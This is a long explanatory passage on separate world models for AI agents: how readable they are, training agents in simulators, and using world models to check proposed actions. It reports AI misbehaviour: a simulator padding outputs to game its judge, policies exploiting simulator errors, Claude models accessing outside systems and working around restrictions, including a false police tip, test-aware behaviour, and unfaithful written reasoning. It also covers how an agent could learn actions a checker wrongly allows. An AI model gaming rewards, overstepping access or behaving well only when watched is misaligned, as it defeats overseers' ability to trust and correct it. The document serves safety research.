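Engineers can build a world model separately from the policy, or extract one later, and still be unable to read it. In Ha and Schmidhuber's racing agent, the separate world model encoded each frame as 32 unlabelled numbers and was far larger than the policy, so it was, if anything, harder to understand.

How legible a model is depends on whether a person can read its state (such as "robot in left passage, vase broken"), follow why the model predicted that state, and find an error before it matters (here, before the robot turns left). A predicted video of the passage may show the vase clearly, but a person can't tell from the video why the model predicted that the vase would still be standing.

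| Format | Reading the state | Following the reason | Finding an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program | Named variables | Line by line, if the program is short | Run it against records, or look for missing rules |
| Text | Words or structured records | No, because an opaque network produces the text | Compare it with real output, if there is one right answer |
| Video | Whatever is in view | No | Watch it, or compare it with real footage |
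| Latent state with a decoder | Only what the decoder shows | No | Compare decoded states with real ones, though the decoder may be at fault |

### Programs

WorldCoder, which Tang, Key and Ellis published in 2024, has a language model write the world model in Python. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the language model writes the state representation, the transition function and the reward function. The agent can then make predictions by running the code, without calling the language model again. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (2024) used tree search to guide the writing and debugging of such programs.

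*Code World Models for General Game Playing* (Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to games with chance and hidden cards. The Google DeepMind agent first plays a few games with random moves and records them. A language model uses these records and the written rules to write functions for the legal moves, the next state, each player's view, the rewards and the end of the game. Each recorded move becomes an automatic test of whether the program reproduces the result. The language model receives the error messages and corrects the program until all tests pass or it reaches the correction limit. The agent then chooses moves by running Monte Carlo tree search on the finished program.

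The team tried ten games, including four it invented so that no language model could have seen them in training. The agent matched or beat Gemini 2.5 Pro, which chose its moves directly, in nine of the ten. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *When a Verified World Model Still Loses*, found a similar advantage in Connect Four, where planning with a program won 29 games to 1 against the language model that wrote the program. Both baselines are opaque policies rather than neural world models, so the results show that a readable model can support strong play in small games, but not that it predicts better than an opaque model.

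The robot's hall fits in six lines of Python:

```python
def step(robot, vase, action):
    if robot == "hall" and action == "left":
        return "left passage", "broken"
    if robot == "hall":
        return "right passage", vase
    return "delivery room", vase
```

A reader can see that turning left breaks the vase, and which line is responsible. Now suppose nobody recorded vases. The log contains only positions, so the language model writes this instead:

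```python
def step(robot, action):
    if robot == "hall" and action == "left":
        return "left passage"
    if robot == "hall":
        return "right passage"
    return "delivery room"
```

This program passes every test that anyone could make from the log, because it always gets the position right, but it lacks the rule that sets the vase to "broken". A reader who already knows about the vase will notice that the program has no variable for it, which they could not tell from a list of 32 unlabelled numbers. Other readers will see nothing wrong with the program.

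### Rules that the tests miss

A program can also lack a rule about something the log records, if the relevant event is rare. Aguilar Martín added a tiebreak to a small board game. The tiebreak decided 2.5% of games between random players but about half of the games between competent ones. A program without it scored 100% on its tests and was at least 98% accurate on the states the planner visited. Over 4,800 games, a hand-built agent that also lacked the tiebreak won 40.4%, while an agent with the true rules won 49.5%.

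The expected harm from a rule that never comes up in testing is

$$\text{danger} = c\,(1-\rho)^N$$

where $c$ is the loss in win rate without the rule, $\rho$ is the probability that a random game triggers it, and $N$ is the number of games in the test. With $\rho$ at 0.025, 20 test games have a 60% chance of missing the rule and 100 games have an 8% chance. If a robot with a log of vases turned left on one trip in a hundred, 50 recorded trips would have a 61% chance of containing no broken vase.

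The GPT-5.4 models in these experiments correctly coded the rules they received in writing, but they did not discover the omitted tiebreak rule, even when given more examples or examples chosen to show it. A program that gets those examples wrong does still fail its tests. A complete written description may therefore be more useful to an overseer than a larger log, though someone has to know what to include.

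This problem did not appear in the small games with fully specified rules, where programs that passed the tests were also correct on the states the planner visited. The danger comes from testing on random behaviour and then planning with a policy that seeks unusual situations. Testing on states that a capable policy reaches would help, but the test would then depend on the choice of policy.

### Hidden information and noise

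In games with hidden cards, a planner needs to guess the hidden state, so Lehrach and colleagues have the language model write an *inference function* as well as a transition function. The inference function takes what a player has seen and returns a possible history of the game. In poker, it might return a deal that fits the player's own cards and the bets so far. The program replays that history, and a test checks that the player would have seen the same things. Passing the test shows that the history is possible, but the function may still return possible histories with the wrong probabilities.

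If the training records never reveal the hidden cards, researchers can't directly test the program's account of hidden events. Lehrach and colleagues call this the "closed deck" setting. They keep only the tests that go from observations to a proposed history and back, and rely on the written rules to narrow the possibilities. A program could still pass with a false account of the hidden events if that account reproduces what the player saw.

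Aguilar Martín built a game called Beacon to show how badly such a test can fail. An incorrect inference function passed all 8,156 checks from random play, but the agent that used it lost every game. Replacing one of the 2,000 random games with one from a trusted planner exposed four errors, enough to reject the function. A search for mistakes found one after examining 17 states. Beacon is artificial, so it doesn't show how common these failures are.

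In another test, Aguilar Martín withheld the rule that hides part of the board in a version of tic-tac-toe. The resulting program was right only 2% of the time about what a player could see. A person who checked only the predicted boards would have missed this, because the program predicted every move's effect on the board correctly.

Programs also become harder to write as the world becomes more complicated. *PoE-World* (2025) reports that methods like WorldCoder struggle beyond simple grid worlds because they search for one large program that explains everything. PoE-World instead combines many small probabilistic programs. In the simplest version, we multiply the programs' probabilities for each outcome and rescale the results to add up to 100%. If one program gives a platform an 80% chance of moving right rather than left and another gives it 60%, the combined chance is 86%. The method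 built models from brief demonstrations, and those models supported planning in complex Atari games, including Montezuma's Revenge. Each small program may be easy to read, but a prediction that depends on dozens of them takes more work to explain.

### Text

Text world models cover settings whose rules nobody can write down in full. Li and colleagues order the formats of these models from free prose to structured records to executable code. Prose is easy for a language model to produce, but it does little to keep one description consistent with the next. A structured record lists objects and their properties, so a script can check, for example, whether a vase that was broken at step 3 is intact again at step 4.

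Developers usually fine-tune a language model on recorded steps. WebWorld, for example, was trained on 1.06 million sequences of actions recorded on real websites. WebDreamer uses a language model as both the world model and the value function, so an agent can compare the likely results of several clicks before making one.

A prediction can describe the complete next state or only what changes. Complete predictions suit structured text games, where each observation is short. On the web, a page's code may run to thousands of words while a click alters only a few elements, so predicting the change takes less compute and is much easier to read. In one comparison, descriptions of changes were about as useful for choosing actions as raw web code at short horizons, but they deteriorated fastest as the horizon grew.

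A list of changes also makes omissions hard to interpret. If the prediction is "the cart now contains one item", the reader can't tell whether the model predicted that the delivery address would stay the same or made no prediction about it. DynaWeb partly addresses this by applying the predicted change to the old page, which produces a complete new page a person can inspect.

Explicit records can make a text model more useful as well as more legible. In the household game ALFWorld, most plans made with Trace2Env's rulebook and state record worked in the real game, compared with almost none of those made with a model that was only prompted. But ALFWorld has fixed rules and a correct next message for every command. A customer's reply to an email follows no fixed rules, and no single reply is correct, so two different predictions may both be reasonable, and it is hard to tell which contains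 an error.

### Video and decoded latent states

Almost anyone can read a video and spot some obvious errors, such as the box that teleported into a humanoid robot's hand. Errors that look plausible are harder to catch, and a video doesn't show what happens to objects out of view.

Video models learn to predict recorded frames, and a planner can compare the videos predicted for different actions. The usual scores for video models, such as visual consistency and pixel error, don't measure usefulness. The Stanford HAI policy brief *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* concludes that no existing benchmark lets policymakers adequately judge a world model for safety-critical use.

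In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent stores and updates the state of the world in persistent code, and a video model turns that state into realistic images. People can read this state even when an object is off screen. The images may still contain details that the code does not determine, so anyone checking a forecast should look at the code as well as the images.

A latent model with a decoder produces pictures too, but its planner uses only the latent state. Tests of MuZero showed that training with a decoder doesn't necessarily make the agent much worse. The more serious problem is that the decoder is learned and makes its own errors, so a wrong picture doesn't always mean a wrong prediction.

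### A clear description can be wrong about the prediction

In a program, the value of `vase` that a person reads is the same value that the next step of the calculation uses. A decoder or a written explanation doesn't guarantee this, and may give a clear account that has little to do with what determines the prediction.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu named a version of this problem *eliciting latent knowledge* in 2021. They imagined an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera will show. A thief might take the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the camera. The AI's latent state could contain the fact that the diamond is gone, even though the predicted video still shows it there. The problem is to train a *reporter*, a network that reads the latent state and answers questions about it truthfully.

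Suppose a camera films the vase, and people label whether the vase is intact after each of 1,000 trips on which the camera worked. One reporter reports the vase's state as the model represents it. Another predicts what a person watching the video would believe. Both answer correctly for all 1,000 trips. If the robot breaks the vase and the impact freezes the camera on an old image, the first answers "broken" and the second answers "intact". The labels can't show which reporter is right, because the frozen image would also fool the people who supply them.

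Text and video models can have this problem even without a reporter. If the training records describe what the camera showed, a perfectly accurate model will predict "vase intact" after the camera freezes. A program trained on the same records would make the same mistake, but a reader could see that its variable refers to the camera image rather than the vase.

Written explanations can omit the real cause of an answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to questions. When a hint influenced the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may be different for newer ones. The study tested answers to questions rather than forecasts of an action's effects, but a text world model could also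 omit the real cause of a forecast when an overseer asks for its reasons.

Tools that explain a network's activations in words may not solve this. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warns that such a tool could report that a model was thinking about being evaluated when its activations don't encode that. Even a correct explanation of the activations may not explain behaviour. For example, the chess networks contained a readable board but mostly did not seem to use it.

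One way to test an explanation is to intervene. If the stated reason for a prediction is that the vase stands in the left passage, moving the vase to the right passage should change the prediction. This is easy in a program, but in a network it requires finding the part that represents the vase, which we may not know how to do.

### Would a readable world model be enough?

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a post from early 2023, argues that people could robustly align an advanced AI if they could understand and edit its world model, even if its plans and values remained opaque. Its main reason is that people care about things in the world, whereas training usually rewards measurements of them. With a readable world model, engineers could penalise a broken vase itself rather than a camera image of one.

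The post proposes several ways to use such a model. Engineers could retrain the existing AI to pursue a concept they found in the model. They could also discard everything except the world model and train a new policy on it, so the old policy's goals would not carry over. Or they could hand-code a search procedure that uses the model to find good actions.

It gives two reasons to expect advanced world models to be readable. The first is the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that useful concepts such as "tree" reflect the structure of the world, so different minds should arrive at similar ones. The second is that many parts of an AI would need to use the same model, which should push it towards a consistent format. Once researchers had decoded that format, they could read the whole model instead of one feature at a time.

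The post acknowledges evidence against this from the language models of its time. When researchers edited a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it discussed the tower as if it were there but didn't mention the tower when asked about Rome. The post suggests that more capable systems may need a more unified model. It also distinguishes a store of concepts from the engine that simulates events, and its arguments for readability apply mainly to the store. That is a significant limitation because an overseer needs the simulation to find out what an action will do.

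A comment under the post sets out a plan in two stages. AI modules would first help people build a world model they understand. Developers would then discard those modules and train a completely new policy only on simulations in that model. The comment is probably by the researcher David Dalrymple (Davidad), because *«Boundaries/Membranes» and AI safety compilation* attributes an adjoining comment to him and the plan resembles his Open Agency Architecture of December 2022, in which people state safety requirements in the formal language of a world model.

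This plan offers an unusually complete separation, because the policy never has direct access to the data. It also makes the policy depend on what the builders include in the model or leave out. A policy trained in the second hall program could not learn to avoid the vase, because nothing in that program represents it. The policy might also exploit mistakes that people missed when they read the model.

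Another commenter objected that a model may contain several versions of a human concept, and that training influences which versions it leaves out. People would then also have to shape how the model learns, because interpreting it after training would be too late. Value-equivalent models support this objection, since they can lose every distinction that doesn't affect the training reward. A third commenter expected models to have readable concepts of objects such as chairs, but was pessimistic about "human values". The concept of an object may be enough to check whether a robot will break a vase.

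Commenters also discussed building the model from natural language, equations and code. One person predicted in reply that such a model would drift towards strange wording, could contain hidden messages, and would grow into terabytes of connected text too expensive to use. Later work shows that cost is not a problem in small games, since all of Aguilar Martín's experiments cost about $2 in language model fees. That work doesn't show whether people could still read a program that described a city.

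*Research Agenda*, a 2025 proposal to build a world model with no agent attached, responds to the claim that advanced models are inherently messy. Its method is to compress a large and varied dataset into the shortest possible description in a language people know, such as Python. The description could define new terms, but each definition would add to its length. Hiding a neural network inside it would make it much longer, because every parameter would count. If the world consists of parts that people can understand one at a time, the shortest description should consist of readable steps.

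The proposal's main evidence is that people can understand their own models of the world by breaking them into parts. But people often can't explain their own judgement, such as a scientist's sense of which experiment is worth trying. A model that one mind can use may also be unreadable to another. The proposal has no worked-out method for dividing raw data into suitable examples, and it compares reading the result to understanding a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

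Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI modelled on the brain, doubts that the format of a world model matters much. In *All of Steven Byrnes's Comments + Replies*, he describes the main danger as a system in which every part, including the world model and the planner, works as designed, and the parts together produce and carry out a plan to kill people. In a separate debate about building AI from understandable parts, he argued that knowing how a model stores information is not enough to distinguish advising a person from manipulating them. Researchers can test whether the format matters by assuming a well-understood one and asking which safety problems it solves. Byrnes expected it to solve very few, and warned that work on better formats could advance AI capabilities instead.

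Byrnes also questioned whether code would stay readable at scale, since an image classifier with 5 million lines of Python and a million meaningless variable names is opaque, as is one with 100 million weights. The other participant replied that code is easier to simplify and prove things about. For example, a network may do modular arithmetic through a complicated series of waves, while a person can write the same calculation in one line. Byrnes answered that modular arithmetic needs no unlabelled parameters, but useful real-world tasks will need them.

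Byrnes's first objection is strong against the idea that a clear format is enough, but weaker against a model in which people can find the particular things they care about, because they could then forbid plans that damage those things. It is unknown whether people could find those things in a model of the real world. The programs that people can now read in full mostly describe games, where someone had already written down the rules.

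## Separate world models as a source of training data

A world model that nobody can read may still be useful for training an agent. A robot can break a simulated vase a thousand times without doing any real damage, and engineers can run many simulations at once. But the training only helps if what the agent learns also works outside the simulation, so the model has to stay accurate as the policy changes.

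### The training loop

In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) ran the whole loop in the video game Minecraft with an agent called Dreamer 4.

| Step | In Dreamer 4 | Does the step need a separate model? |
|---|---|---|
| Collect real transitions | People played for 2,541 hours while software recorded the video and their actions | No |
| Train the model | A network learned to predict the next frame from earlier frames and actions | No, the policy can share the network |
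| Let a policy act inside it | The policy played simulated games that began from recorded situations | Yes, the predictions must hold for a policy that didn't collect the data |
| Score the result | A reward predictor judged whether the agent had completed its task | Yes, the policy should affect the score only through its actions |
| Update the policy | Actions that turned out better than expected became more likely | Yes, the update must not spoil the model's predictions |
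| Test it in reality | The agent played 1,000 hour-long games of real Minecraft | The model plays no part |

Dreamer 4's policy and world model share one large network, so the loop doesn't require separate weights, but it does require influence to run in one direction. The part that chooses actions can read the part that predicts, but the predicting part has no access to the task, so the task can affect a prediction only through the agent's actions. Newt's world model, by contrast, receives the task instruction directly. The last stage of Dreamer 4's training changed only the small policy and value networks. Training the whole network at this stage instead gave a small extra benefit, but the team then had to keep training it on prediction so that it would not lose that ability.

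To teach the policy, Hafner and colleagues selected recordings in which a player completed a task. As another precaution, they kept these recordings out of the predictor's training at that stage, because a model trained mostly on successes will predict success too often.

In the real game, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of episodes, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and found diamonds in 0.7%. A vision-language model trained to imitate the same recordings made an iron pickaxe in 11%. No earlier agent had found diamonds by learning only from recordings. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every run of its predecessor, Dreamer 3, found diamonds within 100 million steps of practice in the real game. Dreamer 4 had human recordings but no practice in the real game.

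People could also play inside the model, which tests it with players other than the policy it was built to train. They completed 14 of 16 tasks, compared with 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model. However, the model's memory covers only 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason.

A world model can also learn from video without recorded actions. When a model trained on 2,541 hours of video had actions for only 100 of them, it gained 85% to 100% of the accuracy that the full set of actions provided, depending on the measure.

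### Qwen-AgentWorld as a simulator

Software agents need a simulator that predicts what a terminal, a website or a search engine will return. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, Zuo, Xiao and colleagues (2026) of Alibaba's Qwen team trained language models to do this in seven domains: external tools, web search, terminals, software engineering, Android phones, web browsers and desktop computers. The models describe screens as text rather than images. The training data came from more than 10 million recorded interactions with real environments.

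Training had three stages. In the first, the model learned to continue the recordings. It also learned to continue specialist texts on subjects such as law and medicine, because simulating a hospital's computer system takes medical knowledge. In the second, it learned from 7,094 examples to reason in writing before each prediction. The third stage was reinforcement learning on about 92,000 recordings. Another language model judged each prediction for format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, and a program checked whether some predictions were right.

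The simulator learned to insert remarks into its predictions saying that an operation had succeeded and every field was correct, which raised the judge's score without making the predictions better. The program's checks and stricter rules for the judge helped limit this. The team also removed recorded steps in which a click or tap left the screen unchanged, since slow loading was usually the cause. This may make the simulator predict too often that an action will have an effect.

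On 2,170 steps from real environments, the larger of the two models scored 58.7 out of 100, compared with 54.7 for the same base model without this training. Web search was the hardest domain, with a score of 37.8.

Zuo and colleagues then used the larger model as a simulator to train agents. Simulation alone did little for agents that use external tools. Their success rate fell from 32.4% to 31.5% on one benchmark, Tool Decathlon, and rose from 21.5% to 24.6% on another, MCPMark. It reached 36.1% on Tool Decathlon and 33.8% on MCPMark when the simulator received written instructions to produce errors, withhold intermediate results or split an answer over several pages. The instructions also described hidden details such as the contents of databases, so part of the gain may come from more accurate simulation rather than harder practice.

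For web search, the simulator generated 1,000 fictional worlds. One contained a ranking of the smartphone market in 2029, with real brands and made-up phone models. The simulated search results only hinted at the answer, so the agent had to open pages and combine what it found. Training on these simulated searches raised the agent's score on WideSearch, a benchmark that requires collecting facts from the real web, from 34.0 to 50.3. Training the same agent with a live search engine raised it to 45.6.

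The claim that simulated training beats training in real environments rests on this comparison, which covers one benchmark, one agent and the first 60 training steps. The simulator may have done better because it led the agent to open more pages. The agent trained in simulation went from opening 2.5 pages per task to 4, while the one trained on live search dropped to 1.5 because real search results often contained enough information. Engineers might get a similar effect by hiding parts of real search results, so the experiment is better evidence for controlling the training conditions than for predicting them with a world model.

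### Separate simulator or shared network

The team also tried having a single network both predict and act. They trained an agent to predict environments' responses, with no practice at using tools, and then tested it directly on agent tasks. The table compares this warm-up with training in the separate simulator, for agents with 35 billion parameters.

| Benchmark | Trained in the separate simulator | Warmed up by learning to predict |
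|---|---|---|
| WideSearch | 34.0 → 50.3 | 33.4 → 46.2 |
| Claw-Eval (everyday digital tasks) | 65.4 → 69.7 | 53.6 → 64.9 |
| QwenClawBench (everyday digital tasks) | 47.9 → 55.0 | 39.8 → 49.4 |
| Tool Decathlon | 32.4 → 36.1 | – |
| MCPMark | 21.5 → 33.8 | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | – | 33.3 → 39.6 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (programming) | – | 64.5 → 67.9 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | – | 42.2 → 47.4 |
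| BFCL v4 (tool calls) | – | 62.3 → 71.3 |

On WideSearch, the only benchmark where both methods started from the same model, the separate simulator led by about four points, while the warm-up did about as well as training on live search. The warm-up also helped on all seven benchmarks, including three from domains outside its training data. So if the only goal is a more capable agent, a shared network gets most of the benefit without anyone having to invent worlds for training.

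The warm-up seems to work because the agent gets better at anticipating what its actions will do. The predictions it wrote before acting in a terminal were right 78.3% of the time, up from 69.9%. Zuo and colleagues also point to ECHO, an agent that roughly doubled its score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by learning to predict terminal output while training on real tasks.

With a separate simulator, engineers can also choose what happens, use the same simulator for many agents, and keep it fixed while an agent changes. The two methods are compatible, since an agent that has learned to predict can then practise in a simulator.

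### Simulated computers made of real software

A simulator doesn't have to predict anything if engineers can build the environment as working software, such as a virtual machine. *False Prophets* (2026), a study of the security of world models, describes learned models as adaptable to more situations than virtual machines but less reliable.

In *Agent World Model in the Wild*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent invent people with jobs, contacts and daily routines, and then build the computers they might use. Each computer had files, messages and copies of websites, and its contents grew from one simulated day to the next. The team kept a day's changes only if running them twice gave the same result. In one task, an agent had to read a message approving an order, compare products in several files, put the right one in a shopping basket and tell a colleague. A program then checked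 the computer's final state.

The system produced 341 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra, a leading OpenAI model, solved about 60% of the ones it tried. Training a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model only on these computers raised its average score across eight outside benchmarks from 42.8 to 53.4. On one of them, which uses more than 100 live websites, its success rate rose from 69.6% to 80.8%. It showed no clear gain on the hardest quarter of the tasks. The model first learned by imitating a stronger one. Without that step, its average reached only 48.1, so practice alone accounts for about half of the improvement.

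The results of training depended heavily on the programs that scored the tasks. Wang and colleagues accepted a task only if its program agreed with two AI judges on all six trial runs. They also told one judge that its verdict was wrong, and rejected the task if the judge changed its verdict. In an experiment with a smaller model, training raised the average score from 22.3 to 31.9 with all the checks in place, but only to 22.6 without the agreement check.

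*SoftwareGym* (2026) generated 182 applications and used recordings from them to train an agent. On OSWorld, a benchmark of real desktop software, the share of tasks the agent solved at least once in three attempts rose from 41.4% to 57.0%. *CUA-Universe* (2026) objects that artificial web pages still differ from actual software, so it builds its training environments from existing applications. Generated software avoids compounding error because the computer carries out each action, but it contains only the rules its generator wrote.

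### Testing robot policies inside video models

Engineers also use world models to test finished robot policies. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues (2025) adapted Google DeepMind's video generator Veo to predict what a robot's four cameras will show after a given series of movements. The policy chooses its next movements from the predicted images, Veo predicts the images that follow, and this repeats for eight seconds. People then judge whether the policy completed the task.

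The team compared eight versions of a policy in the simulator and in more than 1,600 trials with real robots. The simulator ranked the policies accurately, but its success rates were too low. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), two other video models had the opposite bias and made tasks too easy. A simple identity shows when such a bias matters. If $v_\pi$ is a policy's real success rate, $\hat v_\pi$ its rate in the model and $g_\pi = \hat v_\pi - v_\pi$ the gap, then for two policies

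$$v_{\pi_2} - v_{\pi_1} = (\hat v_{\pi_2} - \hat v_{\pi_1}) - (g_{\pi_2} - g_{\pi_1})$$

A world model can rank two policies correctly despite misjudging their success rates, provided its error is the same for both. Suppose policy A succeeds 70% of the time in reality and 50% in the model, and policy B succeeds 60% of the time in reality and 40% in the model. The model underestimates both by 20 points, so it still ranks A above B. But it may be wrong about a new policy trained inside it. If policy C succeeds 65% of the time in the model but only 45% in reality, the model ranks the worst of the three policies first. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), a survey, similarly warns that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misjudge one that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the simulator.

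There are fewer results for robot policies trained inside a video model. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), two such policies completed 25% and 30% of the stages of a bottle-lifting task on a real robot, compared with 10% for the policy they started from. In a separate test on simulated robots, training in a learned model helped less than training in the original physics simulator. *WorldSample* (2026) mixed generated transitions with practice on a real robot, and its policies succeeded more often with less real practice. World Labs' *Building Worlds That Train Robots* (2026) reports that policies trained entirely in simulation worked on several physical robots. Its simulations are not purely learned models, because they combine generated scenes with physics that engineers match to recordings of the real task.

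### Dangerous practice without live access

Simulators are most attractive for safety when real practice would be dangerous. Choromanski and colleagues used an image editor to add hazards to pictures of a robot's workspace, then ran the policy in the video model. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand with its gripper. When told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still lying on it. The team rebuilt both scenes with props, and the real robot made the same mistakes. This is good evidence that a separate world model can reveal unsafe behaviour before anyone gets hurt, at least for hazards that someone has thought of.

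Software agents can also do harm during tests. Axios reported in July 2026 that several of Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests (*Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*). A misunderstanding with a partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a later review that found other misconfigured test environments, none of which had led to a break-in elsewhere.

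In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* disclosed that Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access in all its internal evaluations. OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) states that frontier training now runs without live internet access.

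A simulated web could replace some of that access. If an agent submits a form to a language world model, the model writes a confirmation page and no one receives the form. The model treats the agent's commands as text to continue, so nothing executes them. Generated software offers less protection because it does run the agent's commands, so it still needs a secure sandbox. The main drawback of a predicted web is inaccuracy. Qwen-AgentWorld simulated search worse than any other domain, and an agent that never uses the real web may be poorly prepared for it.

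### Errors that carry over to the agent

An agent may learn the simulator's errors as facts. Zuo and colleagues warn that a simulated search engine can return made-up but plausible claims about the real world, which the agent may later repeat. This is one reason they used fictional worlds, where the agent is less likely to mistake an invented smartphone for a real one. But the agent can still learn false lessons about how things work from a fictional world. If the simulator wrongly predicts that a deleted file can always be recovered, the agent may learn to delete files carelessly.

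Agents can also exploit the simulator's errors, as the VizDoom controller did. In *PlayWorld* (2026), several robot policies did this and earned high rewards in the model while their real-world success rate fell.

Rare events are a harder problem because the simulator is supposed to provide them. Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations*, point out that robot recordings mostly show success, so models learn little about failure. They altered the actions in successful recordings, for example by closing the gripper too late, and had the model generate several possible outcomes. They then trained the model by rewarding videos that followed the altered action and looked physically plausible. Without footage of real failures, this method can't establish which plausible outcome is correct. After a nudge, a cup might wobble and settle or fall and break, and a video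 of either could earn a high reward.

Engineers can also ask for a rare event directly. Qwen-AgentWorld can simulate an installation that fails because the disk is full. But someone has to name the event and decide how often it happens. If the simulated disk fills up in every tenth installation, the agent will train as though that rate were normal.

Finally, an agent may suspect that its surroundings are a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of alignment evaluation cases. A model that considers it may not act on it, but Upstox, an Indian brokerage with a news site, reported that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, generally complied more with safety expectations when it suspected a test. Anthropic called the effect moderate and did not think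 it was hiding important problems.

Simulated worlds may make this worse, since invented products and future dates are easy to notice. Realism is also hard to train for. Zuo and colleagues tried rewarding their simulator when a judge thought its output could have come from a real environment, but the training barely made progress. If an agent can tell a simulator from other environments, its good behaviour in the simulator is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. Training could even teach the agent to be careful only where things look artificial.

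### Checks against reality

The most important check is to measure the world model's errors on the policy trained in it, since errors measured on older policies may not apply. Engineers can run the new policy in the real environment under close supervision, then give the model the same starting points and actions and compare its predictions with what happened. They should include the episodes with the highest simulated rewards, where the policy is most likely to have exploited the model's errors, and repeat the comparison after every round of training. Recordings used to correct the model can't also serve as an independent test of it.

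Engineers need to check the scoring separately, because even a perfect world model will produce a bad policy if the scores are wrong. They can look for test awareness by comparing an agent's behaviour in the simulator with its behaviour in similar situations during ordinary use. Real tests can begin with actions that are easy to undo, such as drafting an email that the agent has no permission to send.

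None of this can confirm that an accident is rare enough. If a policy completes 300 independent real trials without an accident, engineers can conclude with 95% confidence only that its accident rate is below about 1%. If all 1,600 trials behind the Veo study had tested one policy without an accident, that limit would still have been about 0.2%. Showing that a robot injures someone less than once in 100,000 tasks would take about 300,000 injury-free trials, so engineers have to rely on the simulator for accidents that rare, even though that is where they are least able to check it.

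## Using a separate world model to check an agent's actions

Checking an agent's actions requires less of a world model than training the agent in a simulator, where the model must stay accurate across everything the agent might try. To check a proposed action, the model only has to predict what that one action would lead to in the agent's real situation.

### From a proposed action to a verdict

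Suppose the robot in the hall proposes to turn left. A separate world model predicts the next state, in which the robot is in the left passage and the vase is broken. An evaluator, which may be a written rule, a trained classifier or a language model, judges how harmful that state is. The check then allows the action, blocks it and asks for another, or sends it to a person. If $h(s')$ is the harm in state $s'$, the risk of an action is

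$$\text{risk}(s,a) = \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, h(s')$$

The acceptable risk depends on how bad a mistake would be. If a broken vase costs £200 and a needless delay costs £1, blocking the action is worthwhile whenever the probability of breakage is above 1 in 200. A model that predicts only the most likely outcome is no use for this decision, because the harmful outcome is rarely the most likely one.

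The forecast also has to extend far enough ahead to include the harm. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that changes the whole computer's Python version to set up a software project. This solves the immediate problem but breaks other programs that need the old version.

*Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes several responses to a forecast that an action will turn out badly. A *shield* rejects the action or substitutes another, a *safety filter* changes it as little as possible, and *runtime assurance* hands control to a trusted backup. *Recovery* brings a system back from a situation that is already risky. All of these need a safe alternative, so they can't help a robot that has no safe move left.

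The check is most useful when its model is independent of the agent. If the agent exploits an error in its own world model, a checker that uses the same model will get the same optimistic forecast and approve the action. Separate weights don't prevent this if both models were trained on the same flawed log. According to *Towards Safe World Models*, a filter that relies on the planner's camera stream or map can also fail at the same time as the planner.

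Training can also make the checker less independent of the agent. If developers train the agent on the checker's verdicts, the agent may learn to propose harmful actions that the checker wrongly allows.

### Most alarms are false when harm is rare

Suppose 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and the check flags 90% of harmful actions and 5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and the check flags 90 of them. It also flags 4,995 of the 99,900 harmless actions. Only 90 of the 5,085 alarms are real:

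$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 1.8\%$$

Catching every harmful action would raise the share of alarms that are correct to only 2.0%. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 5% to 0.1% instead would raise it to 47%. False alarms also add up over a task. At 5% per action, an agent that takes 20 harmless actions has a 64% chance of setting off at least one, if the alarms are independent.

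How much this matters depends on what an alarm triggers. Asking the agent for a different action takes some time and computation. If a person reviews the alarms instead, 5,085 of them take about 85 hours at one minute each, and a reviewer who sees 55 false alarms for every real one may start to approve actions without reading them.

A second check can help if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Suppose it has the same error rates, and a person sees only the actions that both checks flag. Then 81 of the roughly 331 flagged actions are harmful, or 24%, but the two checks together miss 19 harmful actions instead of 10. If the second check makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, adding it has no effect.

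### Guardrails for software agents

SafePred, a system by Chen and colleagues for agents that operate a computer, uses a language model as the world model. The model receives the screen contents, the task, the recent steps and a list of safety policies. It predicts the proposed action's immediate effect and its longer-term effect on the task, and lists any policies the action would violate. If the predicted risk is too high, the agent receives an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action. The long-term forecast is a single judgement rather than a rollout, because Chen and colleagues consider rollouts unreliable when screens change unpredictably.

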